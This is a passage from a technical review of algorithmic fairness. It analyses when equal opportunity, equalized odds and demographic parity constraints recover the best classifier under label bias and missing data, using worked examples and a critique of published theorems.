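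It can do so by accepting 400 of the people h* rejects (80 positive, 320 negative) and rejecting 100 of the people h* accepts (80 positive, 20 negative). Group A still has 1,200 accepted positives, but its accepted negatives rise from 300 to 600. This reverses the exchange in the proof for equal opportunity, which reduced errors at a fixed true positive rate. Here the constraint makes training add errors, and group A's error rate rises from 20% to 30%.

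In the basic model, noise is uniform on each side of h*, so it doesn't matter which 400 and which 100 people are selected in training. The selection could depend on a feature unrelated to ability.

In general, if training keeps h* for Group B, the error rate in Group A rises by

(1 − q) · w · (t − f),

where q is the base rate and t and f are the true and false positive rates of h*. The rise is larger when h* separates good candidates from bad ones well, so a firm with excellent features loses more than a firm with mediocre ones.

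The trade may still look good on the biased data. In this example it scores better there than rejecting everyone, as long as Group B is less than two thirds of the population. On the true population it can be more or less accurate than plain training, which rejects all of Group B. With 3,000 people in Group A and 1,000 in Group B, equalized odds corrects 300 decisions in Group B but makes 300 correct decisions in Group A wrong, so overall accuracy doesn't change. It would raise accuracy if Group B were larger and lower it if Group B were smaller. Equal opportunity would have corrected the same 300 decisions without adding any errors.

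Hardt and colleagues had already described the mechanism for correct labels. They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate that each group's best classifiers can reach, and show that equalized odds limits every group to what is achievable in the worst-performing one. They consider this an advantage because it gives a firm a reason to collect features that predict well for everybody. That argument fails when group B performs worst because its labels are wrong. Better labels would help, but better features would not, because the features are already perfect in the noise-free case.

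The group that loses is the one that looks more predictable, whichever it is. Akpinar and colleagues simulated label noise of 40% in the majority group and of 0% to 45% in the minority, so that the minority's labels were usually the cleaner ones, and there the minority's decisions drifted away from h*. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, corrupted women's labels in a census data set instead, flipping 30% of them in both directions. When they then required equal true positive rates, accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73%, and they report a similar trend when they equalized both rates. (Flips in both directions defeat equal opportunity as well.)

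All this assumes that the classifier can apply different rules to the two groups. Suppose instead that it has no access to group membership and that the groups are truly identical. Its true rates t and f are then the same in both groups, but its measured false positive rate in Group B is f + w(t − f). That equals f only if t = f, so a classifier can satisfy the constraint only if it accepts good and bad candidates equally often. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for equal true positive rates and labels flipped in both directions.

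### Allowing a small gap

Engineers seldom require exact equality, and a constraint that tolerates a small gap allows h* when mislabelling is rare. With p = 1/2 and η = 0.2, the measured gap between the groups under h* is 0.6ν/(1 + ν). At ν = 1% the gap is about 0.6 percentage points, and a tolerance of five points allows h* until about 9% of Group B's positives are mislabelled.

The constraint is unnecessary in that range, because plain training returns h* in this population until 37.5% of the positives are mislabelled. By then the gap has passed 16 points. When between 9% and 37.5% of the positives are mislabelled, adding equalized odds with a five-point tolerance replaces the best classifier with a worse one. A tolerance wide enough to admit h* where plain training fails would be too loose to rule out real unfairness.

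### Why the stricter criterion is the weaker remedy

A fairness constraint corrects for biased data by excluding classifiers that perform well on the biased records but badly in reality. Adding a second requirement helps only if it excludes more of those classifiers and keeps h*. Equalized odds adds the requirement of equal false positive rates. This never excludes the constant classifiers, which are the competitors to h* that matter in Blum and Stangl's model, but it does exclude h* as soon as any positives are mislabelled. With unlimited data, equal opportunity therefore recovers h* in every case where equalized odds does, and in many others. This matters in practice because Ceccon and colleagues found that even weak label bias could have a sizable effect on the fairness of unconstrained models.

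This ranking depends on the direction of the labelling errors. If a lenient assessor recorded some of Group B's negatives as positive and never the reverse, the recorded negatives would be the clean sample. Equalizing only the false positive rate would then be sound, and equal opportunity would exclude h*. Equalized odds fails in both cases because it uses both labels, and one of them is contaminated. An engineer who knows which recorded label is reliable should constrain only the rate computed from it.

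### The argument from the perfect predictor

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, choose equalized odds mainly because it always permits a perfect predictor, and say that researchers almost always use it for this reason when true labels are available. Equalized odds does always permit a predictor that matches the labels used to check it. But if those labels come from a biased hiring manager, that predictor reproduces the manager's mistakes, and the noise-free case shows that equalized odds can forbid a perfect predictor of true outcomes. Equal opportunity permits the perfect predictor in that case, because the predictor accepts every recorded positive in both groups.

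Yu and colleagues acknowledge that equalized odds relies heavily on correct labels and can mislead when the labels are discriminatory. They therefore assume correct labels and experiment only on data sets whose labels they regard as true, such as people's incomes or whether a defendant reoffended within two years.

The second of these is open to dispute. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2020) examines how far the true error rates of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, could differ from the observed ones if the reoffending labels are biased. In one scenario, white defendants really reoffend at the rate observed for black defendants, so the records miss some of the white defendants' offences. If the omissions are random, this is labelling bias with reoffending as the positive label. The formula above then implies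 that the measured false positive rate for white defendants is too high, and a tool adjusted to give both groups the same measured rate would wrongly flag a larger share of black defendants than of white ones.

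## Demographic parity: why published results conflict

Checking demographic parity requires only people's features and group, so wrong labels cannot distort the check. Missing people can distort it, because their absence changes the mix of features in the data. In the basic model, demographic parity can therefore recover h* when the bias only mislabels Group B's positives, but not when it removes positives and negatives at different rates. Neither of the two main papers reaches this conclusion. Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity for both kinds of bias, while Sharma and Deshpande claim in a theorem that it recovers h* under both.

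### Missing examples

Most of the people h* accepts are positive, so a bias that removes positives removes more of them than of the people h* rejects. Measured on the biased data, the share of Group B that h* accepts is K₁/(K₁ + K₀), where

- K₁ = p[(1 − η)β_POS + ηβ_NEG] counts the surviving people whom h* accepts, and
- K₀ = (1 − p)[ηβ_POS + (1 − η)β_NEG] counts the survivors whom it rejects.

This share equals p only if the terms in the two square brackets are equal. They differ by (1 − 2η)(β_POS − β_NEG), so h* passes the admissibility test only when positives and negatives go missing at the same rate.

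In Blum and Stangl's example, p = 1/2, η = 0 and β_POS = 1/2. Of 1,000 people in Group B, h* accepts the 500 positives. Half of those positives are missing from the data, so h* accepts 250 of the remaining 750 people, or one third. In Group A, it still accepts half of the people.

They stop at this mismatch, but we can calculate its effect on training. If the groups are equally large, the way to equalize the rates with the fewest training errors is to keep h* for Group A and accept 375 of Group B's 750 records: all 250 positives and 125 of the 500 negatives. On the true population, this rule wrongly accepts a quarter of Group B's negatives. Training without the constraint would have made no mistakes, because there is no noise. If Group B were more than four sevenths of the population, keeping h* for Group B and rejecting a third of Group A's positives would produce fewer training errors.

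*How to be fair?* proves a similar result in a more general setting. If selection has harmed only one of two communities, a model that satisfied demographic parity on the original population still shows a gap afterwards, even if someone reconstructs that population's fair distribution.

Demographic parity can still reduce errors when it fails to recover h*. In the hiring files with two thirds of Group B's positives missing, h* accepts 42% of Group B's records and 50% of Group A's. If each group has 1,800 potential applicants, training under demographic parity keeps h* for Group B and rejects 150 of the 900 people in Group A whom h* would accept. On the true population, this adds 50 errors in Group A but avoids the 300 extra errors that plain training makes by rejecting all of Group B.

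The size of the mismatch depends on the noise. With p = 1/2 and only positives missing, the gap between the groups under h* is

(1 − 2η)(1 − β_POS) / [2(1 + β_POS)].

It is widest when η is zero, so demographic parity moves the classifier furthest from h* in the populations where missing positives do not harm plain training.

### Mislabelled positives

Mislabelling leaves everyone's features unchanged and removes no one from the data, so h* accepts the same share p of each group in the biased data as in the population. It therefore passes the admissibility test for any ν.

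The optimality test takes more work. The proof below appears in neither paper, but it adapts the four steps that Blum and Stangl use for equal opportunity. As before, d is the share of a group that h* accepts and the classifier rejects, and e is the share that h* rejects and the classifier accepts.

**Step 1: shrink the disagreement.** The classifier accepts a share p − d + e of the group. That share stays fixed if the classifier gives up a share Δ of its extra people and takes back an equal share of its dropped people. In Group B, a dropped person has a recorded positive label with probability (1 − η)(1 − ν), and an extra person with probability η(1 − ν). The exchange therefore changes the group's recorded errors by

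−2Δ(1 − 2η)(1 − ν),

which is below zero. The same formula with ν = 0 covers Group A. The exchange can continue until d or e reaches zero.

The second step is to match the groups. Demographic parity requires e − d to be the same in both groups. Once each group has only dropped people or only extra people, the classifier must differ from h* in the same direction and by the same share in both.

**Step 3.** Errors change linearly as that share grows, so the best classifier is at one end of the range, which means it is the rule that rejects everyone, the rule that accepts everyone, or h*.

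**Step 4: compare the three.** The comparison is the one already made for equal opportunity, with nobody missing. The left-hand side of the acceptance condition becomes 1 − 2η + 2rνη, which is always positive. The rejection condition becomes

1 − 2η − 2rν(1 − η) > 0.

When labelling bias is the only bias, demographic parity recovers h* under exactly the same condition as equal opportunity. The two criteria permit different sets of classifiers, but under either one, the only permitted classifiers that can outperform h* on the biased data are the two constant ones, which satisfy both criteria. The condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient.

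Solving it for ν gives

ν < (1 − 2η) / [2r(1 − η)].

Plain training has the same limit without the r, so the constraint multiplies the tolerable amount of mislabelling by 1/r. With η = 0.4, plain training fails once a sixth of Group B's positives are mislabelled. If Group B is a quarter of the population (r = 1/4), training under demographic parity fails only once two thirds are mislabelled.

The result still holds if, in addition to the mislabelling, Group B's positives and negatives are also removed at an equal rate. The same proof works with r replaced by Group B's share of the biased data, which is smaller than r, so the condition is easier to meet.

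### What demographic parity can do that equal opportunity cannot

Labelling errors often run in both directions. Suppose the hiring manager marks a third of Group B's positives as negative and a tenth of its negatives as positive. Of the 1,800 applicants from Group B, 690 now have a positive label, and h* accepts 430 of those 690. Its measured true positive rate is 62%, against 67% in Group A, so it fails exact equal opportunity. It still accepts 900 of the 1,800 and satisfies demographic parity.

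The proof also holds when negatives are recorded as positive with probability μ, because the exchange in Step 1 still reduces errors as long as ν + μ is below 1. We then need to compare h* with the constant rules. In this example, rejecting everyone appears to avoid 40 errors in Group B but adds 300 in an equally large Group A, so h* makes fewer errors overall. The common advice to choose demographic parity when the labels are untrustworthy is therefore sound in this model, provided that nobody is missing from the data or that people are missing regardless of their labels.

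A smaller advantage of demographic parity is that it can be measured on a larger sample. Equal opportunity relies on Group B's recorded positives, which may be few. With 1,000 people in Group B, p = 1/2, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.9, only 50 positives keep their label, so the measured true positive rate of h* has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The acceptance rate of h*, measured on all 1,000 people, has a standard error of 1.6 points.

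Demographic parity also requires a weaker assumption about the population when noise varies from person to person, up to a maximum of δ. The corresponding theorem for equal opportunity assumed that h* has equal true positive rates in the two groups, but here h* only has to accept the same share of each group. To show this, with an argument that is again in neither paper, we score each classifier by its number of errors, then subtract λ/r for each person it accepts in Group B and add λ/(1 − r) for each person it accepts in Group A. These adjustments cancel for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. So if h* has the lowest score for some λ, it also makes the fewest errors among the classifiers that satisfy the criterion. Such a λ exists whenever 1 − 2δ − 2rν(1 − δ) > 0.

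The last inference works only if h* satisfies demographic parity on the data. Otherwise the λ terms don't cancel for h*, and finding a λ that favours it proves nothing about constrained training.

### Blum and Stangl's verdict

Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate under labelling bias, writing that it "experiences similar limitations as in the Under-Representation Bias model". They also omit it from their table of results because, they say, it cannot recover h* even when η = 0. All of this also appears in the published version of their paper.

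In their only numerical example, half of Group B's positives are missing and nobody is mislabelled, so the example has no bearing on labelling bias. With η = 0 and nobody missing, the recovery condition is 2rν < 1, which holds for every ν below 1 as long as Group B is no more than half the population.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half of them positive, and 60% of Group B's positives are recorded as negative. Of the 500 people h* accepts in Group B, 200 are labeled positive and 300 negative, so plain training rejects the whole group. Under demographic parity, h* makes 300 recorded errors, compared with 700 for rejecting everyone in both groups and 1,300 for accepting everyone. Training with the constraint therefore recovers h*, a perfect classifier that plain training would have missed.

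Blum and Stangl state that when the two biases are combined, h* violates demographic parity even on minimally biased data. This is true if positives and negatives go missing at different rates, however slight the difference, but mislabelling does not contribute to the violation.

### Sharma and Deshpande's theorem

Sharma and Deshpande noticed that the earlier paper offered a single example against demographic parity and no general theorem. They supplied one, for the basic model with uniform noise. It states that demographic parity recovers h* if and only if

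- β_POS(1 − η)[1 − 2η − 2r(ν − η)] + β_NEG · η[1 − 2η − 2r(1 − η)] > 0, and
- β_POS · η[1 − 2r(1 − ν) − 2η(1 − r)] + β_NEG(1 − η)[1 − 2η(1 − r)] > 0.

When β_POS = β_NEG = 1, the first line reduces to 1 − 2η − 2rν(1 − η) > 0 and the second to 1 − 2η + 2rνη > 0. For labelling bias, the theorem therefore agrees with the four-step proof and contradicts Blum and Stangl.

It also contradicts them on missing examples, and there it is wrong. When η = 0, the two inequalities reduce to β_POS(1 − 2rν) > 0 and β_NEG > 0. If nobody is mislabelled, they hold whenever any of Group B's positives remain in the data, so they hold in the example with half the positives missing. But in that example h* accepts one third of Group B's records and one half of Group A's, so training under demographic parity cannot produce it.

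The theorem formally requires all three bias parameters to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes an example with no missing negatives and no mislabelling. But the theorem also fails for an example that meets this requirement. If 1% of the negatives also go missing and 1% of the surviving positives are mislabelled, the conditions still hold for any r, and h* still accepts only 34% of Group B's records.

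The error is in the last step of the proof. Like the proof for equal opportunity, this proof has to rule out a threshold above the gap between η and 1 − η in one group and below it in the other. To do so, it equates each classifier's acceptance rates on the biased and original data, citing an earlier corollary. That corollary covers only true positive rates. The paper remarks after the corollary that it extends easily to demographic parity, but gives no proof.

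It does not extend to unequal removal, and a short calculation shows why. Let t and f be a classifier's true and false positive rates in Group B, measured against the true labels, and let q′ be the share of true positives among the people who remain in the data. The acceptance rate is

q′t + (1 − q′)f.

Random removal changes q′ but not t or f. In the example, q′ falls from 1/2 to 1/3 while t stays at 1 and f at 0, so the acceptance rate of h* also falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The acceptance rate stays the same only if removal is equally likely for positives and negatives, or if t = f, in which case the classifier is no better than chance.

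The theorem is Theorem 7 in Sharma and Deshpande's preprint and Theorem 4.3 in the conference version, and both versions contain the faulty step. Another theorem in the appendix, on demographic parity under repeated rounds of bias, has a related gap. Sharma and Deshpande look for a λ that would produce h* but never check whether h* satisfies demographic parity on the data left after those rounds.

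### Measuring parity on people without labels

Checking demographic parity doesn't require labels, so the engineer can do it on data other than the biased records. In the true population, h* accepts the same share p of each group, so checking parity on a representative sample of that population is enough to make h* admissible again under any of the biases in the model. The sample must include features and group membership, but not outcomes.

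The engineer still has to count errors on the labelled records and can do so in two ways. These lead to different conditions, and neither paper derives either condition for this procedure.

The simpler way is to count errors on the biased records as they stand. The four steps above then give the same rejection and acceptance conditions as for equal opportunity, with missing examples included, plus one more:

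β_NEG + β_POS(1 − 2ν) > 0.

This extra condition always holds if no more than half of Group B's positives are mislabelled. It fails when most positives are mislabelled and most negatives are missing. Suppose Group B has 500 positives and 500 negatives, h* is perfect, 90% of the positives are recorded as negative, and 90% of the negatives are missing. The data contain 50 recorded positives and 450 recorded negatives among the people h* accepts, and 50 recorded negatives among those it rejects. A classifier that accepts all the true negatives and rejects all the true positives has the right acceptance rate and makes 100 recorded errors, while h* makes 450. Equal opportunity would exclude this classifier, because its true positive rate is zero.

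The alternative is to weight the surviving records so that Group B's size and mix of features match the representative sample, and to count errors with those weights. Here Sharma and Deshpande's theorem turns out to be correct. Their proof averages over the original features throughout, as if the bias had changed people's chances of a positive label but had left everybody in the data. With s′₊ and s′₋ for the biased class probabilities of the people h* accepts and rejects in Group B, their two conditions are equivalent to

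- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(2s′₊ − 1) > 0, and
- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(1 − 2s′₋) > 0.

Weighting is not always an improvement. In the hiring files with missing positives, s′₊ is 2/5, and the weighted procedure recovers h* as long as Group B is less than 5/8 of the population. Counting the records as they stand allows up to 3/4. The weights restore Group B to its full size without correcting its labels' skewed balance, so the misleading records gain influence over the outcome. (Weighting records until the groups have equal label rates is a different remedy, and it changes that balance directly.)

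Obtaining the sample is the hard part in practice. Bargh and colleagues show that demographic parity is equivalent to requiring each group's share of the people selected to match its share of the population. A census figure for Group B's share of the population is not enough to check this, because the share of those selected has to come from the same population. There are 1,800 potential applicants from each group, but in the hiring files h* accepts 900 people from Group A and 500 from Group B. Group B is then 36% of those accepted, and comparing this with its 50% share of the population would make h* look unfair. The engineer has to run the classifier on the sample itself, which means collecting the same features, measured in the same way, for people who may never have dealt with the firm.

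Some institutions already hold such data. If a bank is missing repayment records only for the applicants it refused, its file of all applications is the sample it needs. A firm has no equivalent file if its strongest candidates from Group B never apply, because the bias has already shaped its applicant pool.

That firm also has to decide which population it cares about. If the missing candidates will start to apply once the firm treats them better, the wider population is the right one, and h* is the rule to aim for. If they will stay away whatever the firm does, its skewed files accurately represent its future applicants, and plain training returns the most accurate rule for those applicants.

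## One population worked through under each criterion

The theorems establish when constrained training returns h*, but not how accurate the classifier is when training returns a different one. A worked example can show that accuracy. With r = 0.25, p = 0.5 and η = 0.2, a population of 4,000 has 3,000 people in Group A and 1,000 in Group B, and h* classifies 80% of each group correctly.

### Three biased versions of the data

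In every version, Group A's records are sound. Among the 1,500 people h* accepts there, 1,200 are positive and 300 negative, and among the 1,500 it rejects the numbers are reversed. Group B's records depend on the bias:

| Group B | h* accepts: positive | h* accepts: negative | h* rejects: positive | h* rejects: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Missing positives (β_POS = 0.2) | 80 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
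| Mislabelled positives (ν = 0.5) | 200 | 300 | 50 | 450 |
| Both | 40 | 140 | 10 | 410 |

These counts come from the eight weights that Blum and Stangl list in their proof, one for each combination of group, decision by h* and recorded label. Every version includes all the negatives. The proportions would be exact with unlimited data, so sampling error does not affect them.

A method from Hardt and colleagues helps find the best classifier under a constraint. It starts from an existing yes-or-no classifier and looks for the best equalized odds rule that can be built from that classifier's decisions and people's group membership. Four numbers describe such a rule: for each group, the share it accepts of the people the old classifier accepted, and the share it accepts of those the old classifier rejected. The error rate and the constraint are both linear in these four numbers, so the problem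 is a linear program. An optimum therefore lies at a corner of the permitted region, and only a few candidates need checking.

The same method works for the other two criteria. Building on h* loses nothing here, because everyone on the same side of h* within a group has the same chance of each label. Some solutions accept only a fraction of the people on one side, so the classifier must split them, either at random or by a feature unrelated to the outcome.

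The table shows accuracy on the true population after training on each version, with Group A's and Group B's accuracy in brackets.

| Training | Missing positives | Mislabelled positives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.5% (A 80, B 50) | 72.5% (A 80, B 50) | 72.5% (A 80, B 50) |
| Equal opportunity | 80% (A 80, B 80) | 80% (A 80, B 80) | 80% (A 80, B 80) |
| Equalized odds | 80% (A 80, B 80) | 72.5% (A 70, B 80) | 78.0% (A 77.3, B 80) |
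| Demographic parity | 77.9% (A 80, B 71.4) | 80% (A 80, B 80) | 77.9% (A 80, B 71.4) |

### Plain training and equal opportunity

In all three cases, plain training produces a classifier that rejects everyone in Group B, because recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives among the people h* accepts there (100 to 80, 300 to 200 and 140 to 40). The classifier gets 500 of Group B's 1,000 true outcomes right, while h* would get 800. With the 2,400 correct decisions in Group A, its total is 2,900 out of 4,000, or 72.5%.

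For equal opportunity, take the version with both biases. The tempting rule is the one plain training picks, which keeps h* for Group A and rejects all of Group B. It makes 600 errors on Group A's records and only 50 on Group B's. But its true positive rates are 80% and 0%, so the constraint excludes it. From the proof for equal opportunity, only three candidates remain:

- h* makes 600 errors on Group A's records and 150 on Group B's, 750 in total.
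- Rejecting everyone makes 1,500 + 50 = 1,550.
- Accepting everyone makes 1,500 + 550 = 2,050.

Training therefore returns h* by a wide margin. The other two versions give the same result. When positives are missing, h* makes 720 errors, compared with 1,600 for rejecting everyone. When positives are mislabelled, the counts are 950 and 1,750.

### Equalized odds

When positives are only missing, h* has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups' records, so equalized odds permits it. There is a quick way to see that it also wins. Under equalized odds both groups share one true positive rate t and one false positive rate f, so the error rate on the records is

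P(1 − t) + (1 − P)f,

where P is the share of all records, from both groups, with a positive label. For h* this is 20% whatever P is. For rejecting everyone it is P itself, which is 1,600/3,600, or 44%. Removing more of Group B's positives could never bring P below 20%, because Group A's 1,500 positives would still be 43% of the remaining 3,500 records.

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, prove a general version of this for data in which groups or labels appear in the wrong proportions but every label is right. They split the bias into two parts, and the constraint corrects the first, however large it is. The second part remains, so the constraint recovers h* only if h* is robust enough to withstand it. For equalized odds, the first part covers any change in how people with a given label divide between the groups,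 while a change in the overall share of positives falls in the second. In this example that share falls from 50% to 44%, a change well within what h* can withstand.

The theorem doesn't cover wrong labels. When half of Group B's positives are mislabelled, training keeps h* for Group B and degrades Group A's classifier to match Group B's measured false positive rate of 40%, as the section on equalized odds showed. Group B gains 300 correct decisions and Group A loses 300.

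With both biases, h* accepts 40 of Group B's 50 recorded positives and 140 of its 550 recorded negatives, for a measured true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 25.5%. Group A's classifier has to raise its false positive rate from 20% to 25.5% while keeping its true positive rate at 80%. The way to do this with the fewest added errors is to accept about 109 of the people h* rejects (22 positive, 87 negative) and reject about 27 of those it accepts (22 positive, 5 negative). That adds 82 errors, which lowers Group A's accuracy to 77.3% and puts overall accuracy at 78.0%. On the biased records, this solution makes 832 errors, compared with 1,550 for rejecting everyone, so training selects it.

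Equalized odds does better here than with mislabelling alone, even though the data is worse, because the missing positives leave fewer people to mislabel. Only 50 of the 550 recorded negatives are really positive, compared with 250 of 750 when nobody is missing.

### Demographic parity

With mislabelling alone, h* still accepts 50% of each group. It again makes 950 errors, while the constant rules make at least 1,750, so training returns h*.

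When positives are missing, h* accepts 180 of Group B's 600 records, or 30%, against 50% in Group A. Training can equalize the rates by accepting fewer people in Group A or more in Group B. Measured on the records, rejecting 600 more people in Group A would add 360 errors. Accepting 120 more in Group B would add only about 109, because that group is small and the added people include a few positives. So training keeps h* for Group A and accepts 300 people in Group B, made up of the 180 that h* accepts and 120 of the other 420.

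Those 120 are two sevenths of the records h* rejects. In the true population, two sevenths of the corresponding 500 people is about 143, of whom 29 are positive and 114 negative. The classifier therefore makes 86 more errors on Group B than h* does, which leaves it 71.4% accurate there and 77.9% accurate overall. Adding mislabelling changes nobody's features, so there are still 180 and 420 records on the two sides of h*, the cheaper adjustment is still the same one, and the result is again 77.9%. (Sharma and Deshpande's theorem for demographic parity would put 80% in both cells, for the reason given in the previous section.)

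This classifier doesn't satisfy demographic parity in the population. It accepts 64% of Group B and 50% of Group A, because a classifier with equal rates on these records must have unequal rates in the population.

### Failing to recover h* and failing to help

Blum and Stangl judge a constraint by whether it recovers h*, and demographic parity fails that test in two of the three versions. It still raises accuracy in both by 5.4 points out of a possible 7.5. Equalized odds also fails when both biases are present, but gains 5.5 points. Someone choosing a training method who can't verify which biases are present should consider these gains as well as exact recovery.

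The biased records would hide them, as in the hiring example. In the version with both biases, plain training has the highest accuracy on a held-out sample of the same records, at 81.9%, followed by equal opportunity at 79.2%, equalized odds at 76.9% and demographic parity at 76.0%.

Maity and colleagues found a milder reversal when they compared a tight equalized odds constraint with a loose one on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. On test data that resembled the training data, the tight constraint scored 66.0% and the loose one 66.8%. When they made four groups, defined by sex and race, equally large in the test data, the tight constraint scored 65.2% and the loose one 63.4%. The second result counts as an improvement only if the balanced population is the one that matters.

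Unlike recovery of h*, a partial improvement depends on plain training doing worse, and a small change in bias can abruptly change what plain training returns. With η = 0.2, plain training rejects all of Group B if fewer than a quarter of the positives remain, and returns h* if more than a quarter do. If β_POS is 0.3 instead of 0.2, demographic parity gives 78.2%, almost the same as before, but plain training now gives 80%, so demographic parity goes from a gain of 5.4 points to a loss of 1.8.

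Equalized odds goes through a similar change under labelling bias:

| Share of Group B's positives mislabelled (ν) | Plain training | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 80% | 74.8% |
| 40% | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 60% | 72.5% | 71.6% |

The tie at 50% is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Equalized odds helps only when ν is between 37.5% and 50%. Below that range, plain training is already right, and above it, the errors added in Group A outnumber those avoided in Group B.

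Maity and colleagues describe the same pattern for a different constraint, equal error rates in the two groups. They write that if the training data under-represents a minority only slightly, enforcing the constraint may lower accuracy in the target population, because a constraint ordinarily reduces accuracy and there is too little bias to correct to make up for the loss. They also construct a case in which the best rule for the target population is fair, yet the constrained classifier is less accurate than the unconstrained one. Knowing that h* would satisfy the criterion in an unbiased world therefore doesn't establish that enforcing the criterion will improve accuracy.

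Equal opportunity has 80% in every column here, but it can do harm in a different population. Suppose the groups are equally large, 90% of Group B's positives are mislabelled, and nobody is missing from the data. With 2,000 people in each group, h* makes 1,340 errors in total against the recorded labels, while rejecting everyone makes 1,100. Training under equal opportunity therefore rejects everyone and is right half the time, compared with 65% for plain training.

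### Harm when plain training is already perfect

That failure requires extreme mislabelling, but equalized odds can do harm with very little, as the noise-free case in the section on equalized odds suggests. If η is zero in the earlier population of 3,000 people in Group A and 1,000 in Group B, and 10% of Group B's positives are recorded as negative, then plain training, equal opportunity and demographic parity all return h*, which makes no mistakes on the true population.

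Under equalized odds, training must accept 9.1% of Group A's 1,500 negatives to match Group B's measured false positive rate of 50/550. These wrong acceptances, about 136 in total, lower Group A's accuracy from 100% to 95.5% and overall accuracy to 96.6%.

In this population, equalized odds does not beat plain training at any level of labelling bias. Once more than half of Group B's positives are mislabelled, plain training rejects the whole group and its accuracy drops to 87.5%. By then, accuracy under equalized odds has already fallen to 87.5%, and it keeps falling as ν rises.

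## When the groups differ or the bias is not random

The results so far assume that h* treats the two groups alike in the true population, and that the bias affects Group B's members regardless of their features. But groups often differ in the share of members who repay loans or fall ill, and a prejudiced manager probably harms borderline candidates more than obviously excellent ones.

### Unequal base rates

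Suppose η is 0.2 in both groups, but h* accepts 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B. In Group A its true positive rate is 80%, as before, and its false positive rate is 20%. Out of 1,000 people in Group B, it accepts 300, of whom 240 are positive, and rejects 700, of whom 140 are positive. Its true positive rate in Group B is therefore 240/380, about 63%, and its false positive rate is 60/620, about 10%. So h* violates all three criteria on the true population, before any bias enters the data.

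Label noise causes h* to violate equalized odds and equal opportunity. In both groups, 80% of the people h* accepts are positive and 80% of those it rejects are negative. But h* rejects a larger share of Group B, so it also rejects a larger share of that group's positives. Without label noise (η = 0), h* is a perfect classifier and violates only demographic parity.

The table shows accuracy on the true population when η is 0.2 and each group has 1,000 people. In the second column, half of Group B's positives are mislabelled.

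| Training | Sound data | Half of Group B's positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 71% |
| Equal opportunity | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Equalized odds | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Demographic parity | 74% | 74% |

On the biased data, plain training rejects all of Group B. Each constraint improves on that, but none returns h*. Equal opportunity keeps h* for Group B but rejects 105 of the 500 people h* would accept in Group A, which lowers that group's true positive rate to 63% and adds 63 errors. It produces the same classifier on unbiased data. Sharma and Deshpande showed that the same classifiers satisfy equal opportunity before and after this kind of bias, so in this example the constraint still undoes the effect of the mislabelling. It returns the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity, but this is no longer the most accurate classifier overall.

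Maity and colleagues prove that enforcing a fairness constraint cannot recover the best rule for the target population if that rule violates the constraint. They add that researchers commonly assume the best rule satisfies it. For example, those who recommend more representative photographs as a cure for unequal error rates in face analysis implicitly assume that the best classifier for a representative population would have equal error rates.

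An engineer who doesn't know whether the labels are biased therefore can't know whether equal opportunity will help or hurt. It gains 5.8 points if half of Group B's positives are mislabelled, and loses 3.2 points if the labels are right. Constraining the difference in acceptance rates to exactly 20 points would return h* in both cases, but the engineer would have to know how much the groups really differ to choose that number.

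Without noise, the prospects for equal opportunity are much better. Write p_A and p_B for the shares of each group that h* accepts. When η = 0, the steps of Blum and Stangl's proof carry over, and equal opportunity recovers h* if

(1 − r)p_A + r · p_B · β_POS(1 − 2ν) > 0.

This holds for any amount of bias short of relabelling all of Group B's positives, as long as Group B has no more true positives than Group A. The shares do not appear in the earlier conditions because they are equal there. Here a low base rate in Group B helps because it gives the misleading records less weight.

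### Bias that depends on features

The other assumption is that the bias does not depend on features. Suppose instead that the hiring manager recognises obvious talent in either group but readily fails members of Group B when the résumé is ambiguous. The next table describes two groups of 1,000 people with identical true outcomes. In both versions of the records, the manager marks 120 of Group B's 570 positives as negative.

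| Résumé | People in each group | True chance of a positive outcome | Group B's recorded chance, errors spread evenly | Group B's recorded chance, errors all among the borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 90% | 71% | 90% |
| Borderline | 300 | 60% | 47% | 20% |
| Weak | 400 | 30% | 24% | 30% |

The best classifier, h*, accepts strong and borderline candidates in both groups and is right 73% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly, plain training rejects Group B's borderline candidates and is right 70% of the time, while equal opportunity and demographic parity both return h*.

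If all the errors are among borderline candidates, plain training makes the same mistake as before, but the constraints no longer correct it. The true positive rate of h* now appears to be 330/450, or 73%, in Group B, against 79% in Group A, so exact equal opportunity excludes h*. Constrained training instead accepts only the strong candidates in Group B and rejects 180 of the borderline candidates in Group A to equalize the measured rates at 60%. Accuracy falls to 68.2%, lower than with plain training.

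Demographic parity does slightly worse, at 67%. It permits h* because h* accepts 60% of each group regardless of the labels. But accepting only the strong candidates in both groups produces fewer recorded errors, so h* fails the optimality test.

A larger Group A made equal opportunity work in Blum and Stangl's model, but here it makes things worse for Group B. If Group B is less than 24% of the population, training keeps h* for Group A and must raise Group B's measured rate to 79%. Accepting about 284 weak candidates does this with the fewest recorded errors, because weak candidates look better than borderline ones in the records. Group B's accuracy is then 56%, against 67% under plain training. Random bias preserves the order of Group B's members, so a constraint only has to move the cut-off. When the bias reverses the order, no cut-off on the recorded chances gives the right decisions.

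*How to be fair?* describes this assumption as a simplification needed for the mathematics. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) give the same assumption as the reason mislabelling does not change true positive rates in their model.

### Other errors in labels and scores

Liao and Naghizadeh's model drops two of Blum and Stangl's assumptions. It has no gap around one half, and h* need not satisfy any criterion in the true population. Each person has a numerical score, such as a credit score, and people with higher scores are always more likely to be qualified. A firm chooses a cut-off score for each group. It gains a fixed amount from each qualified person it accepts and loses a fixed amount on each unqualified one.

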